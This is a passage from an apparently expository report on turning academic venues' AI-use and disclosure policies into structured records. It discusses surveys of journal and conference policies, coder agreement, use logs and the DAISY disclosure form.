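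Treating every doubtful case as required would burden many authors here. Editing for readability is probably among the most common uses of a language model, and many authors who write in a second language could not say exactly where editing ends and translation begins. If all of them had to disclose, the policy would come close to the any-use rule that ICLR gave up after 2026. A better test is whether the author gave the model any full sentence in another language. The author knows the answer, and two co-authors would usually give the same one. The test is a little arbitrary, since a paragraph with three Korean phrases counts as editing and one with a short Korean sentence counts as translation. ICLR did not write this test either, so the record should label it as the encoder's.

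### What to encode, what to ask the author and what to ask the editor

Overlapping entries are one of several difficulties that come up when someone encodes a policy, and different people are able to resolve them.

| Difficulty | Example | What the record can hold | Who settles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threshold | NeurIPS 2026: an "important, original, or non-standard" component | The wording and the venue's own examples | The author, or the editor if permission is at stake |
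| Overlapping categories | ICLR 2027: implementing methods and creating code | Both entries and a rule for choosing | The author, by answering a factual question |
| Fact only the author knows | ICB: whether the authors drew the conclusions themselves | The condition | The author |
| Appeal to judgment | ACM: disclose when uncertain | A default for the answer "not sure" | Usually no one |
| Rule on another page | A journal that follows ICMJE | A link, with the version and date | The editor, if the version is unclear |

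ACM's rule relies on authors' judgment but is still easy to encode. It tells authors to disclose when they are uncertain, so a program can require disclosure whenever an author answers "not sure". The author still has to judge whether there is any doubt, but nobody has to resolve it. By contrast, an instruction such as "use AI responsibly" has no default and no test, so the encoder can only quote it.

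Vague thresholds cause the most trouble. The software should ask authors what the model did, rather than "Were the model's changes substantive?" Authors are no better able to answer that than they were to apply the original rule, and asking it makes the software appear to have checked something. For Elsevier's rule, it could ask "Did the model reorder or rebuild sentences?" and then "Did it change any claim?" These questions replace the publisher's threshold with the encoder's interpretation, so the record should label them as an interpretation and include the original wording. Some thresholds can't be reduced to facts. Except in easy cases, no series of factual questions would establish whether the authors' contribution to an EJIL paper "clearly outweighs" the model's.

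An author who is unsure whether a use of AI must be disclosed can usually settle the matter by disclosing it. If the doubt is about whether the use is permitted, the author should ask the editor, preferably before drafting, because disclosing a prohibited use does not make it acceptable. Disclosing by default is riskier at a venue such as BJPS, where declaring more AI use can lead to rejection without review, so the author may want to ask the editor about disclosure there too.

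A program can easily ask about facts that only an author knows, such as whether the researchers interpreted the results themselves, but it has to accept the answer because such facts are hard to check. It also has to rely on co-authors to report which tools they used, so it may need to question each author separately.

Many venues rely on rules published on other pages, so an encoder can write one record for a society such as ACM and have each conference's record point to it. When ACM changes its policy, the encoder only has to update that one record for the change to apply to every conference that relies on it.

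Pointing to the society's current policy is convenient, but the record may then include a rule that took effect after the author submitted. The record should therefore point to a dated version. If a journal follows ICMJE without naming a version, the encoder has to ask the editors which one applies.

One page of a venue's site can also refer to another. ICLR's author guidelines list an "AI use statement" as required and refer authors to the separate policy for details. A program that read only the guidelines could record that the statement is required, but not what it must contain.

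### A specification for venues to fill in

So far the encoder has been an outsider working from a published page. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that venues write the record themselves. Their minimal specification would have a venue set out for each role:

1. the tasks the policy covers,
2. the workflows it permits and prohibits,
3. the disclosure each workflow requires,
4. the evidence the venue will collect and keep,
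5. the error rate it will tolerate against people who complied, and
6. the graduated consequences of a confirmed breach.

The items on tasks, permission, disclosure and consequences match fields in the record above. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia include the items on evidence and errors because they want to test statistically whether people have followed a policy. Outsiders can rarely fill these in because venues seldom publish the figures, but authors don't need them to decide what to disclose.

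Their longer version for peer reviewers adds an appeals process, a reason for every prohibition and a class of grey-zone workflows. In their example policy, a reviewer may write a review and have a model correct its language, but may not have a model write the review from the manuscript or choose the scores. Having a model expand the reviewer's brief notes into a full review falls in the grey zone, because the expansion may preserve the reviewer's judgment but may also shift the emphasis or add criticisms the reviewer never made. We had the same difficulty in nearly every author policy with results sections drafted from notes.

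Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want such a case kept in a separate class unless the venue has explicitly resolved it. The venue would also specify in advance how it would respond, for example by requesting disclosure instead of imposing a sanction. This makes the class more useful than the value "unclear", which means only that an outsider could not work out the answer. NeurIPS described something like a grey zone for its 2026 position papers, but only after the deadline. If the organisers had filled in this specification beforehand, authors would have known which uses were risky and what they risked. A venue could abuse the class by putting every awkward case into it and never deciding any of them, and the label would be worth very little without a default response.

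Recording workflows instead of tasks is also an improvement, though it makes the record longer. AAS permits supervised drafting but forbids an unread introduction. Both fall under "Draft parts of a paper", so a single "draft text" entry cannot represent the rule. Workflows would allow two entries, one permitted and one prohibited. For ICLR, however, an encoder would have to write perhaps three or four workflows for each of the 28 tasks, which seems excessive for a policy that draws no such distinctions.

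Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia chose no file format and left the terms in their sketch undefined, so by Vaughan's definitions it is not yet parseable, let alone interpretable. They argue that writing such a record is worthwhile even if no software ever reads it, because the venue has to decide which uses it means to prohibit before the first case arrives. This seems right, since a blank field is easier to notice than a missing sentence, and several of the ambiguities in earlier sections seem to exist because nobody made a decision.

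### Older databases of publisher policy

Librarians have had a similar problem with open access for much longer. Publishers have rules on which version of an article authors may post online, where they may post it and how long they must wait. Jisc, a British membership organisation that provides digital services for education and research, summarises these rules in a database formerly called Sherpa Romeo. The service is 20 years old, according to Jisc's *Open policy finder*. Infra Finder's *Sherpa Services, Sherpa Romeo, Sherpa Juliet and OpenDOAR* lists it as holding 3,503 publisher policies and data on the policies of 28,000 journals.

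Several features of the database would suit AI policies. They appear in Sherpa Services' *Sherpa Legacy API Documentation* (2024), a guide for programmers:

- One policy record can serve many journals, which would suit a publisher such as Elsevier.
- For research funders' policies on archiving, the fixed values include "requires" and "encourages", and separate values for a policy that does not mention the subject and for having no policy on it. "Encourages" is just what ICLR's recommended tasks need.
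- Funder records can hold one starting date for new projects and another for existing ones. BJPS's clause on papers already under review calls for the same pair.
- Each source link has a type, such as policy, guidance or information, so a user can tell a rule from advice about the rule.
- Editors record when they last reviewed a policy and when they last contacted the publisher. A policy from 2023 that someone confirmed last week is more reliable than the same policy with no check since 2023.

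The database also omits empty fields, which is a weakness to avoid. Its documentation explains only that a missing value is "probably because it's not set", so a user cannot tell whether the publisher's policy doesn't address the point or the database editor never checked. This may be a minor nuisance for an open access policy, but it matters more for AI disclosure because an author should act differently in the two cases.

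Sherpa's editors also kept a free-text field for conditions that do not fit easily into their data model. They still needed it after many years, which suggests that records of AI policies will need one too. Software should show the field's contents to a person and not try to act on them. The field will probably be used more for AI policies, because they contain terms such as "substantive" that require judgment, while open access rules mostly concern things that can be counted or named, such as a twelve-month embargo.

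Transpose, a database of journals' policies on peer review and preprints, keeps its entries as YAML files that users can edit, according to the project's *policies database*. Users can therefore correct mistakes without special software. *The Scholarly Communication Platform Framework* (2023) defines a format for exchanging statements about journals so that users can trace where each came from. If BioRender and a university library record the same journal's AI policy differently, a format like this could keep both entries with their sources, and a person could compare them with the journal's page.

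### How far a rights language would help

ODRL can express much more than these databases. A policy can inherit rules from a parent policy, as a journal does from its publisher. A program that encounters a profile it does not recognise must stop processing the policy, which is a sensible fail-closed rule. Vaughan judges that ODRL does more to make policies interpretable and actionable than the other systems the draft surveys, though it does not specify how a program should find a policy or confirm that it is genuine.

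Some of its standard behaviour would nevertheless give authors wrong answers. If a publisher permits drafting with an AI model and one of its journals prohibits it, a journal record that inherits the publisher's rules will contain both a permission and a prohibition. By default, W3C's model voids the entire policy when rules conflict, so a program would report that the journal has no valid AI policy. An encoder can specify that prohibitions win, which is right in this case, but then a journal could never allow something its publisher prohibits. A profile would have to add the working rule from earlier, to follow the most specific page, because it is not a built-in option.

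When an ODRL policy links to its replacement, a program must treat the old policy as void and fetch the new one. This is correct for someone who wants to play a film today, but wrong for a philosopher who submitted to BJPS in September 2026, because the journal's October policy applies only to new submissions. A system for manuscripts has to choose the policy by submission date and keep the old ones available.

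ODRL's concept of a consequence also fits journal penalties poorly. In ODRL, a consequence is a further duty that applies when an earlier one is not fulfilled, such as paying a fine on top of doing what was originally due. This could describe a request for a corrected statement, but it doesn't fit desk rejection or retraction, which are actions the venue takes on the paper and which leave the author with no duty to fulfil.

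An encoder could work around these problems with a carefully written profile, but few conference organisers are likely to learn ODRL to publish a page of rules. Vaughan's survey includes a much simpler system, TDMRep, which website owners use to reserve the right to mine their text and data. It has one central property, set to 1 or 0, in a file at a fixed address. Vaughan attributes its success to this narrow scope. Venues could start with a similarly small file recording whether every paper needs an AI statement, whether a model may draft text, and which dated page has the full policy. CVPR could easily fill in the entry on statements. BJPS would need a third value for drafting, and EJIL would have to refer authors to the full policy.

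## Summarising many policies and keeping the summaries correct

Until venues publish their own records, anyone comparing hundreds of policies depends on summaries compiled by outsiders. These compilers have to find the right page for every venue, fit the policy into a few categories and notice when it changes. Readers usually can't detect a mistake at any of these steps from the finished table.

### How He and Bu classified 5,114 journals

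*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all ranked in the top quarter of their subjects by citations. Less-cited journals may well have different policies.

They collected the policies twice. In January 2025 they looked up each journal by name, read its guidelines for authors and set aside anything about reviewers or images. In October 2025 they automated most of the work:

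1. A program searched the web for each journal's name, serial number and publisher to find its homepage.
2. It favoured the sites of well-known publishers and discarded sites such as ResearchGate and Wikipedia.
3. A crawler used a language model to locate the policy page. The model returned only addresses, which gave it less opportunity to invent text. The program then kept every paragraph that contained "AI", "artificial intelligence", "LLM", "generative AI", "language model" or "ChatGPT".
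4. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, removed passages about reviewers, editors or images and classified the rest.
5. He and Bu checked by hand the sites that had refused automated access or turned out not to belong to a journal.

The keyword filter can keep a rule but drop its exemption. If one paragraph requires authors to disclose AI tools and the next reads "Spelling and grammar checkers are exempt," the program drops the second because it contains none of the keywords. This has little effect on He and Bu's results, because they did not record exemptions, but it would matter to anyone who reused the method to fill in a full policy record.

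When the two models disagreed about a category, a person decided. Most of these cases were policies that described themselves as "open" or "liberal" but had a clause requiring disclosure. He and Bu went by the clause, which seems right, since the clause is what an author can break. The January results were:

| Category | Journals | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure required | 3,556 | 69.5% | Authors may use AI but must disclose it |
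| Not mentioned | 1,529 | 29.9% | No rule on authors' writing, or too little text to decide |
| Strict prohibition | 27 | 0.5% | Authors may not use AI for writing |
| Open | 2 | 0.04% | Authors may use AI and need not disclose it |

About 70% of the journals therefore had a policy. The true share may be a little higher, because "not mentioned" also covers text with too little information to classify. That category probably also includes some journals that allow AI without mentioning disclosure, since the models could label a policy "open" only if it explicitly waived disclosure. One of the two open journals, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, waives disclosure because its office cannot screen for AI use consistently.

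The "strict prohibition" label is broader than some of the policies it is applied to. He and Bu told the models to use it for journals that prohibit AI in academic writing, including for editing and translation. One of their examples, the *Annals of Mathematics*, refuses papers "generated using AI products", which does not obviously cover a paper whose grammar a model corrected. The other, the *Journal of Numerical Mathematics*, also refuses generated papers, mainly because a tool cannot take responsibility as an author. An author who trusted the label might avoid a journal that would have accepted a lightly edited paper.

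He and Bu also report that 96.8% of the journals allowed AI for writing and editing, but only 62.9% allowed it for checking language and grammar. Hardly any editor would allow AI to write text but forbid it to correct grammar, so the lower figure probably reflects how many policies mention grammar checking rather than how many journals would permit it.

### How accurate are the labels?

He and Bu don't report how accurate their two models were or how often they agreed. They say that researchers reviewed all the final outputs, but not how many errors those researchers found. Newer models would probably misread fewer policies, but we would still need an accuracy figure to know.

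A high accuracy figure could mislead. Of the 3,585 journals with a policy, 3,556 required disclosure, so a program that always answered "disclosure required" would be correct for about 99% of them but miss every ban. Many journals also share a publisher's policy, so misreading one page could give hundreds of journals the same wrong label.

By October, nearly 800 more journals had moved into "disclosure required", mostly from "not mentioned", which would bring the category to about 85%. Publishers were certainly adding policies during those months, but He and Bu had also switched from searching by hand to using a crawler, so some of the increase could come from pages the manual search had missed. Running the crawler on archived copies of the January pages would show how much of the increase came from new policies.

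The errors could also affect He and Bu's comparison of how quickly AI-assisted writing grew in journals with and without a policy, two groups they formed by merging their categories. If some journals in the no-policy group do have policies, any difference between the groups will look smaller than it is.

### Finer categories for fewer venues

AAAI-26 prohibited AI drafting but allowed polishing, a rule that fits none of He and Bu's categories. *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2024) rates 64 computer science conferences from 1 (extremely restrictive) to 5 (extremely lenient), and its 3 covers such rules because it is for conferences that allow some uses and restrict others. Three of the researchers rated each policy independently, and they used the majority rating. They rated societies separately from conferences, giving AAAI the society a 4 and its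 conference a 3.

Those ratings describe the rules of 2023 to 2025 and are now out of date. The scale also has a lasting weakness because it combines permission and disclosure in one number. A 4 means a conference allows most uses if authors report them, and a 5 means it allows almost everything without a report. A conference that introduced a disclosure form and changed nothing else could therefore seem to have become stricter about AI use.

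In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) sorted 63 AI and language-processing conferences and 48 medical journals into four classes according to their rules for reviewers. One class, "active", is for venues that run AI-assisted reviewing themselves. The team collected the policies by hand in May 2026 and saved the relevant excerpts and web addresses.

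| Class | Conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partial | 32 | 18 |
| Active | 1 | 1 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |

Venues in the partial class also have tags for what they allow, such as polishing a review's grammar, and what they restrict, such as uploading the manuscript. The tags show how venues in the class differ. For example, ACL and KDD, a data-mining conference, are both "partial", but ACL is tagged as allowing reviewers to polish their reviews, and KDD as prohibiting them from uploading the manuscript. Of the 18 medical journals in this class, 15 prohibit uploads.

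A missing tag is harder to interpret. KDD has no tag for polishing, which could mean that its policy forbids polishing or doesn't mention it. ICML has no tags at all because its policy states only what is banned. According to AI Usage Cards' guide to conference deadlines, ICML also let authors choose in 2026 between a stricter and a more permissive rule for their paper's reviewers. One label for the whole conference can't express this, because the rule varied from paper to paper.

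### Conditions that summaries lose

AI Usage Cards' *AI Disclosure Policies by Major Journals* (2026) summarises the rules of 17 publishers and journals and seven conferences, as of March 2026, in about a sentence each. According to its AAAI entry, authors must disclose AI writing tools and state their own intellectual contribution. The entry omits the ban on generated text at AAAI-26, the latest edition at the time, although the same site's guide to deadlines describes the ban correctly.

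The entry probably derives from AAAI's general policy, which allows AI in a publication only if the manuscript documents its role. The summary makes this necessary condition look sufficient, so an author could conclude that a section drafted by a model was acceptable as long as the paper mentioned it.

In its 2027 call for papers, AAAI lets authors "judiciously use" generative AI to prepare manuscripts if they follow the society's policies. The entry "Disclosure required" is therefore roughly right for 2027, and a compiler who now replaced it with last year's ban would make it wrong again.

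Other entries in the table also omit conditions, including the one for IEEE. IEEE's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Generated Text*, as reproduced on a conference site, require authors to disclose generated content. The second paragraph, which matters to most authors, places editing and grammar correction generally outside the rule.

| Venue | Entry in the table | Venue's own rule | What the entry omits |
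|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Name the AI tools and describe their role | Also identify the sections with generated content; disclosure of editing is only recommended | The sections and the exemption |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | Disclose AI writing assistance | Describe a model if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | The threshold and the exemption for editing |
| ICLR, 2026 | Disclose in an appendix | Disclose in the paper's text and in the submission form | The form |

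*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* summarises IEEE's policy as applying to any use of AI, which appears to leave out the same exemption. The IEEE and NeurIPS summaries mostly lead to unnecessary disclosure. The ICLR entry is riskier, because an author who followed it would have left part of the submission form unanswered.

### Rules that are out of date, and names that are wrong

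In *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, the table's entry for Science is outdated. It contradicts the paragraph just above the table, according to which Science now permits AI-generated text if authors cite the AI appropriately. Someone evidently updated the paragraph but not the table, so a program that extracts tables would collect only the outdated version.

AI Usage Cards lists a disclosure rule for Science, which is the right kind of rule today, but dates it from January 2023, when Science announced its ban. An integrity officer checking a paper submitted in March 2023, when the ban still applied, would wrongly conclude that disclosure had been enough.

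A venue's own website can also be out of date. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, for a 2027 conference on computing education, quotes an updated ACM policy on authorship. ACM now sets expectations for responsible use instead of trying to make authors disclose every use of a language model. RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from another ACM conference, quotes the older rule that authors must fully disclose AI-created content, which may have been correct when RESPECT's organisers copied it. Comparisons that still give full disclosure as ACM's rule, and conference records that rely on that rule, need checking against ACM's own page.

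A less common problem is that a summary confuses two venues. *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* has a row for the "Accountability in Research (ACL) Conference", but *Accountability in Research* is a journal unrelated to ACL. A reader can guess what happened, but software might attach the conference's rule to the journal. Including a serial number for each journal, like those He and Bu used in their searches, would prevent this.

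### Claims that cover too many venues or people

AI Usage Cards concludes from its table that "Every venue prohibits AI authorship," but Agents4Science required an AI first author. The next sentence restricts the claim to major publishers and conferences, where it is much more defensible, but a reader who copies only the first sentence loses that condition. Nahar and colleagues report that none of the 64 conferences in their sample allowed AI authors, which Agents4Science does not contradict.

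Combining author and reviewer policies in one count causes a similar problem. Nahar and colleagues found that half of their conferences, 32 of 64, had an AI policy for authors or reviewers in the later of the two years they studied. Of these, 31 had rules for authors but only 11 had rules for reviewers. Citing "half of conferences" in an article about peer review would overstate the share with rules for reviewers almost threefold.

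The "active" class in the survey by Fichtl and colleagues combines AI use by reviewers with AI use by organisers. AAAI is in this class because it supplies an AI-generated review for each paper. AAAI also lets human reviewers use AI tools to improve a review's wording but not to generate its content, and it bars them from entering a paper into a system that could share it with others. By the survey's definitions, these rules for reviewers would be a partial policy with tags for polishing and uploads. Because each venue can have only one class, the label for what the organisers do has replaced the label for what reviewers may do, whereas separate fields would have kept both.

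### What fits in a short label

A short label works when the rule is the same for every paper at the venue. For 2027, CVPR requires an AI statement in every paper, so the label "statement: always" is complete. Labels can also record whether an AI policy exists and when someone last read it, which is enough for most counts of how policies have spread.

A single label can't summarise a venue's policy when different papers there fall under different rules. In 2026, for example, NeurIPS allowed any writing tool in the main track but required position papers to be substantially human-written. "Permitted" and "prohibited" would each be wrong for one track, and "partial" would help neither group of authors. Thresholds and exemptions cause the same problem, because the answer depends on what the model did. In these cases, the most useful label is one that refers the reader to the full record.

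Some summaries reduce the problem by labelling tasks instead of venues. In its *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, Enago, a company that sells editing services, gives separate labels to tasks such as formatting manuscript data. Each entry combines labels such as "Disclosure Required" with a summary and an extract from the policy. This takes more space than a table row, but readers can see at once whether the label fits the policy's wording.

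### A source and a date for every field

A compiler should attach a source to each field, because one venue's answers often come from several pages. For 2027, the main AAAI entries would be:

| Field | Value | Source | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' use | Permitted, "judiciously" | Call for papers | AAAI-27 |
| Disclosure | AI's role documented in the manuscript | Society's publication policy | All AAAI publications |
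| Location | Section not stated; acknowledgements unavailable at submission | Submission instructions | AAAI-27 |
| Reviewers' use | Improving the wording of a review only | Society's publication policy | AAAI reviewers |
| Organisers' use | One AI review per paper, without a rating | Call for papers | AAAI-27 |

A compiler who had read only one of these pages would have recorded AAAI's policy incorrectly. The submission instructions contain no rule on AI use, so someone who read only those would conclude that AAAI had "no policy". Someone who read only the call would conclude that authors may use AI without disclosing it. The instructions still affect where authors can disclose AI use, because they require authors to omit acknowledgements from the version for review. An author who followed AI Usage Cards' advice to disclose in the acknowledgements would have to remove the statement before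 submitting.

Each field also needs its own dates, because a reader can't tell from "Updated December 2026" at the top of a table of 24 venues which rows anyone checked. The date of the last check should change only if a person or program has compared the live page with the saved copy.

### Two codings and an agreement figure

Two people should fill in the fields separately and compare their answers before discussing them. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers that match, but this can be misleadingly high when nearly every policy has the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

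Suppose two coders read 100 policies and decide whether each requires disclosure:

| | Second coder: required | Second coder: not required |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: required** | 84 | 6 |
| **First coder: not required** | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 policies, so their observed agreement is 0.88. Each coder answers "required" 90 times. If they had assigned the same numbers of answers at random, both would say "required" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the policies and "not required" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes the expected agreement 0.82. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

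κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

So the coders' agreement is only a third of the way from chance to perfect. The table shows that this is because the second coder agreed on only four of the ten policies that the first marked "not required". These are the entries that could lead an author to omit a compulsory statement, so someone should read them a third time, and the coders probably need a clearer definition of "required".

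Nahar and colleagues reported a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.832, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Alpha can handle three raters and treat a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. They attributed the remaining disagreement largely to ambiguous policies.

Calculating agreement separately for each field is better, since coders may agree easily on where a statement goes but poorly on what is exempt. If 200 journals share a publisher's policy, the coders should count it once, or a single easy page will dominate the agreement figure. Each coder should also search for the policy pages independently, because two coders who read only AAAI's submission instructions would agree perfectly on the wrong answer, "no policy".

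Language models can do one or both codings, as they did for He and Bu. People should then check all the disagreements and a random sample of the policies on which the models agree, because two models can misread a policy in the same way.

### Re-checks, change logs and unknown values

Conferences need a new entry each year, filled in when the call for papers appears. Until then, the new entry should be marked as unknown and the old one should keep its year. Journals have no yearly cycle, and if He and Bu's October figures are roughly right, about one in six changed category in nine months, so checking once a year is too slow for a table that authors rely on. Software can compare pages with saved copies every week, and a person only needs to read the pages that have changed.

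When one journal announces changes to its AI policies, the policy summaries for the publisher's other journals should be checked too. *PLOS Medicine* announced such changes in December 2026. In May, Fichtl and colleagues had labelled *PLOS Digital Health*, from the same publisher, as prohibiting AI use by reviewers. That label may still be right, but the announcement is a good reason to check it.

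A change log should keep the old value, the new value, the relevant dates and the reason for the edit. The reason matters because if the journal changed its rule, the old value is still right for earlier submissions. But if the compiler misread the rule and later discovers, say, that the *Annals of Mathematics* never banned editing, the old value was wrong for every submission, and anyone who used it should be told. The log would also help researchers separate changes in policy from changes in method, which is difficult to do with He and Bu's two rounds.

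Finally, the published table should keep the record's values for "not stated", "unclear" and "not checked". The table in AI Usage Cards has an answer in every cell for all 24 venues, even though many policies leave the location or contents of a statement open. An author who reads "Not checked: the site blocked access on 12 November" knows to open the journal's page before submitting.

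## Recording AI use and producing the disclosure statement

A policy record covers what a venue requires. To produce a disclosure statement, software also needs a use record, a structured list of what AI did on one manuscript and who checked it. Only the authors can supply most of this, and they are unlikely to remember it accurately by submission. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and generated ideas alone, with AI, or in a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether a sentence or idea was their own, most often after mixed work. These were creative tasks, not research, but a paper takes months and can mix the contributions just as thoroughly. Authors should therefore record each use of AI the same day.

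### What to write down

Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* recommends recording the stage of the research, the kind of contribution, the tool or model, how far its output shaped the interpretation or presentation, and how people checked that output. The record also needs the date and the part of the paper where the AI was used.

Two templates from AI Usage Cards add further fields. *AI policy newsletters for researchers* includes a log with a field for the input, such as a human draft or synthetic test data, which helps show whether a passage is AI-generated text or AI-assisted editing. *AI tools for research* includes a template with a field for whether authors accepted, modified or rejected the output. Rejected output rarely matters to readers, but a journal such as BJPS, which asks authors to declare any use in conception or research, may still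 expect them to disclose it.

Suppose a chatbot rewrites an author's draft for readability and also writes the analysis code. The use record might look like this, with an invented product name:

```yaml
- tool: ExampleChat 4
  date: 2026-11-12
  task: rewrite for readability
  part: [introduction, discussion]
  first_version: author
  extent: rebuilt sentences in most paragraphs
  claims_altered: 1          # "may reduce" became "reduces"
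  output: modified
  check: {by: first author,
    how: compared with draft and restored the claim}
- tool: ExampleChat 4
  date: 2026-11-19
  task: write analysis code
  part: results
  first_version: model
  extent: whole script; removes incomplete records, fits regression
  output: accepted
  check: {by: second author, how: refitted regression in other software}
```

The extent field contains facts and avoids words such as "minor" or "substantial", which are thresholds that each venue sets for itself.

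One entry for each task and part of the paper is probably enough. Recording every prompt would be tedious, and the result would be nearly useless to readers. Authors should still save the conversations separately in case a journal asks for them.

The record could also include a field for any decision that the authors based on a model's output. This would record Mirończuk's distinction between routine and cognitive delegation. Delegation is cognitive when authors use the output to decide which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. The task name alone doesn't show this, since "find references" could be either kind. Authors would still have to describe these decisions honestly.

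### Vocabularies for describing AI use

If authors describe tasks in their own words, software can't reliably match those descriptions to a policy. The International Science Council's 2025 consultation paper compares several ways of describing AI use. A badge such as "AI-assisted" is easy to read but can't show what authors used each tool for. IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit guides users through a set of questions, but it handles one tool at a time, and users must repeat the process for each part of the work.

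The consultation paper is more favourable to frameworks that combine fixed task categories with free description. The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) framework has 14 categories, adapted from the roles that journals use for human contributors. The Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT) sorts tasks into broad and narrow types and indicates how much human oversight each one needs. Yana Suchikova, who led the work on GAIDeT, discusses it in an interview, Pinter and Suchikova's *Taxonomy of Delegation* (2025). The consultation paper concedes that such detail takes effort. Kari Weaver, one of its two authors, also created AID, so its favourable view is not independent.

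Other schemes are narrower. In April 2025 STM, a trade association of academic publishers, issued recommendations for classifying AI use in manuscript preparation only. GAMER is a reporting guideline for generative AI in medical research.

Even with a shared vocabulary, it is difficult to decide where editing ends. The table below sorts four uses of AI into the categories in a proposed global standard, in Ahmetoglu and colleagues' DAISY form, and in ICLR's 2027 lists.

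| What the model did | Proposed global standard | DAISY | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar | Editing or rewriting | Language editing | Edit for readability |
| Rewrote a paragraph | Editing or rewriting | Language editing, or writing and drafting | Edit for readability |
| Drafted results from notes | Drafting text | Writing and drafting | Draft parts of the paper |
| Wrote the analysis code | Computer code; perhaps data cleaning or quantitative analysis | Coding assistance; perhaps analytical support | Create or edit code; perhaps implement methods or clean data |

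The proposed standard puts a corrected comma and a completely reworded paragraph in the same category, so the category alone isn't enough to apply Elsevier's rule. DAISY separates "improve language and readability" from "draft or rewrite text", but a paragraph rewritten for readability fits both. Authors should therefore record what the AI did first and choose a venue's category later. Software can usually convert a description such as "rebuilt sentences in most paragraphs" into the category "editing", but it can't recover the description from the category.

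### The proposed global standard

*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for peer-reviewed research articles in every field. The project is a focus track of the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity and has support from the International Science Council, STM, COPE and the Global Young Academy. Its second consultation round ran from July to October 2026 and the team plans a third, so the standard is still a draft and no author has to follow it yet.

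The draft has 18 task categories, from generating ideas to editing, but authors should disclose AI use in these tasks only when it "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. They should ask whether a reader or reviewer in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. Judgement delegated to AI counts even if a person later verified the result. Spelling and grammar fixes and polishing generally don't count if they don't change the meaning, and authors in doubt should disclose.

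This test works well for the analysis code, since a reader who relies on the regression would want to know who wrote it. It works less well for the rewritten draft. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers may regard language editing as substantive while other fields treat it as routine, so two authors with identical records of AI use could correctly reach different answers. Everyone using the standard would then answer the same question in the same vocabulary but could apply different thresholds.

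The team also proposes that small uses of AI can add up to one that authors should disclose. This is sensible, but it makes a record of use almost essential, because nobody can judge the combined effect of 50 small edits without some note of them.

The consultation leaves open whether every paper should carry a disclosure statement, even if only to report no substantive use of AI. At present, a missing statement might mean that the authors used no AI, judged their use too minor to report, hid it or never thought about it. A compulsory statement would at least rule out the last possibility. Weaver and colleagues worry that it would burden everyone and single out AI use, which may soon be ordinary.

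They also discuss how much authors should report about their checks. Their sample wordings range from a generic sentence about reviewing AI-generated content to a description of who reran the analyses and against which data. The longer version takes only a line if authors fill in the record when they do the checking. It would be an excessive burden, as some people consider it, if authors had to reconstruct the checks at submission.

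### DAISY, a form in place of a blank box

DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research) is a form in which authors rate AI's contribution to six activities as none, low, medium or high. They can add notes on what it did and where. They also enter the tools, the data they supplied, any safeguards and the human checks. The form then generates a statement for them to edit.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed it from 11 publishers' policies, existing research and sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written a disclosure statement. One professor said it would never occur to her to declare language improvements, and then remembered she had also used AI to come up with titles. This suggests that some underreporting happens because people don't think of a particular use when asked how they used AI.

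To test the form, the team recruited 31 researchers, who each chose a paper they had helped to write. The participants first wrote a statement unaided, then completed DAISY and edited what it produced. The lead author checked each statement for six elements:

| Element | Unaided | DAISY, unedited | DAISY, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% | 77% |
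| Version | 19% | 42% | 42% |
| Part of the paper | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Authors' responsibility | 16% | 81% | 77% |
| Extent | 13% | 74% | 71% |

Disclosure statements contained an average of 1.9 elements when participants wrote them unaided and 4.4 with DAISY, or 4.2 after editing. Before writing unaided, participants had read a definition that named every element except extent, yet only about one in six stated which part of the paper AI had affected. Listing the required content in a paragraph, as many policies do, may therefore be much less effective than giving each item its own box.

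Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement was inevitable, because the form collects most of what the score measures. Everyone also wrote the unaided statement first, so practice may have improved the later ones. The lead author, who had helped design the form, scored the statements.

It is unclear from the study whether the longer statements were more accurate, because nobody compared them with logs. One participant first reported that GPT-4o had helped with grammar and that the authors had written all the content. With DAISY, the same person reported that ChatGPT 5.2 had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and worked on several figures or tables. If the later account is right, the earlier one was false. But the reported version had also changed, and "ChatGPT 5.2" was the example printed on the form, so the participant may have either corrected a mistake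 or copied the example. A form that collects facts for publication should probably show the format of a version number without using a real one.

A form's categories can also limit what people report. DAISY has no category for literature searches, and only three participants added this use while editing, although ten had mentioned using AI for literature in their research generally. They may not have used it on the paper they chose, but the missing category could also explain part of the gap.

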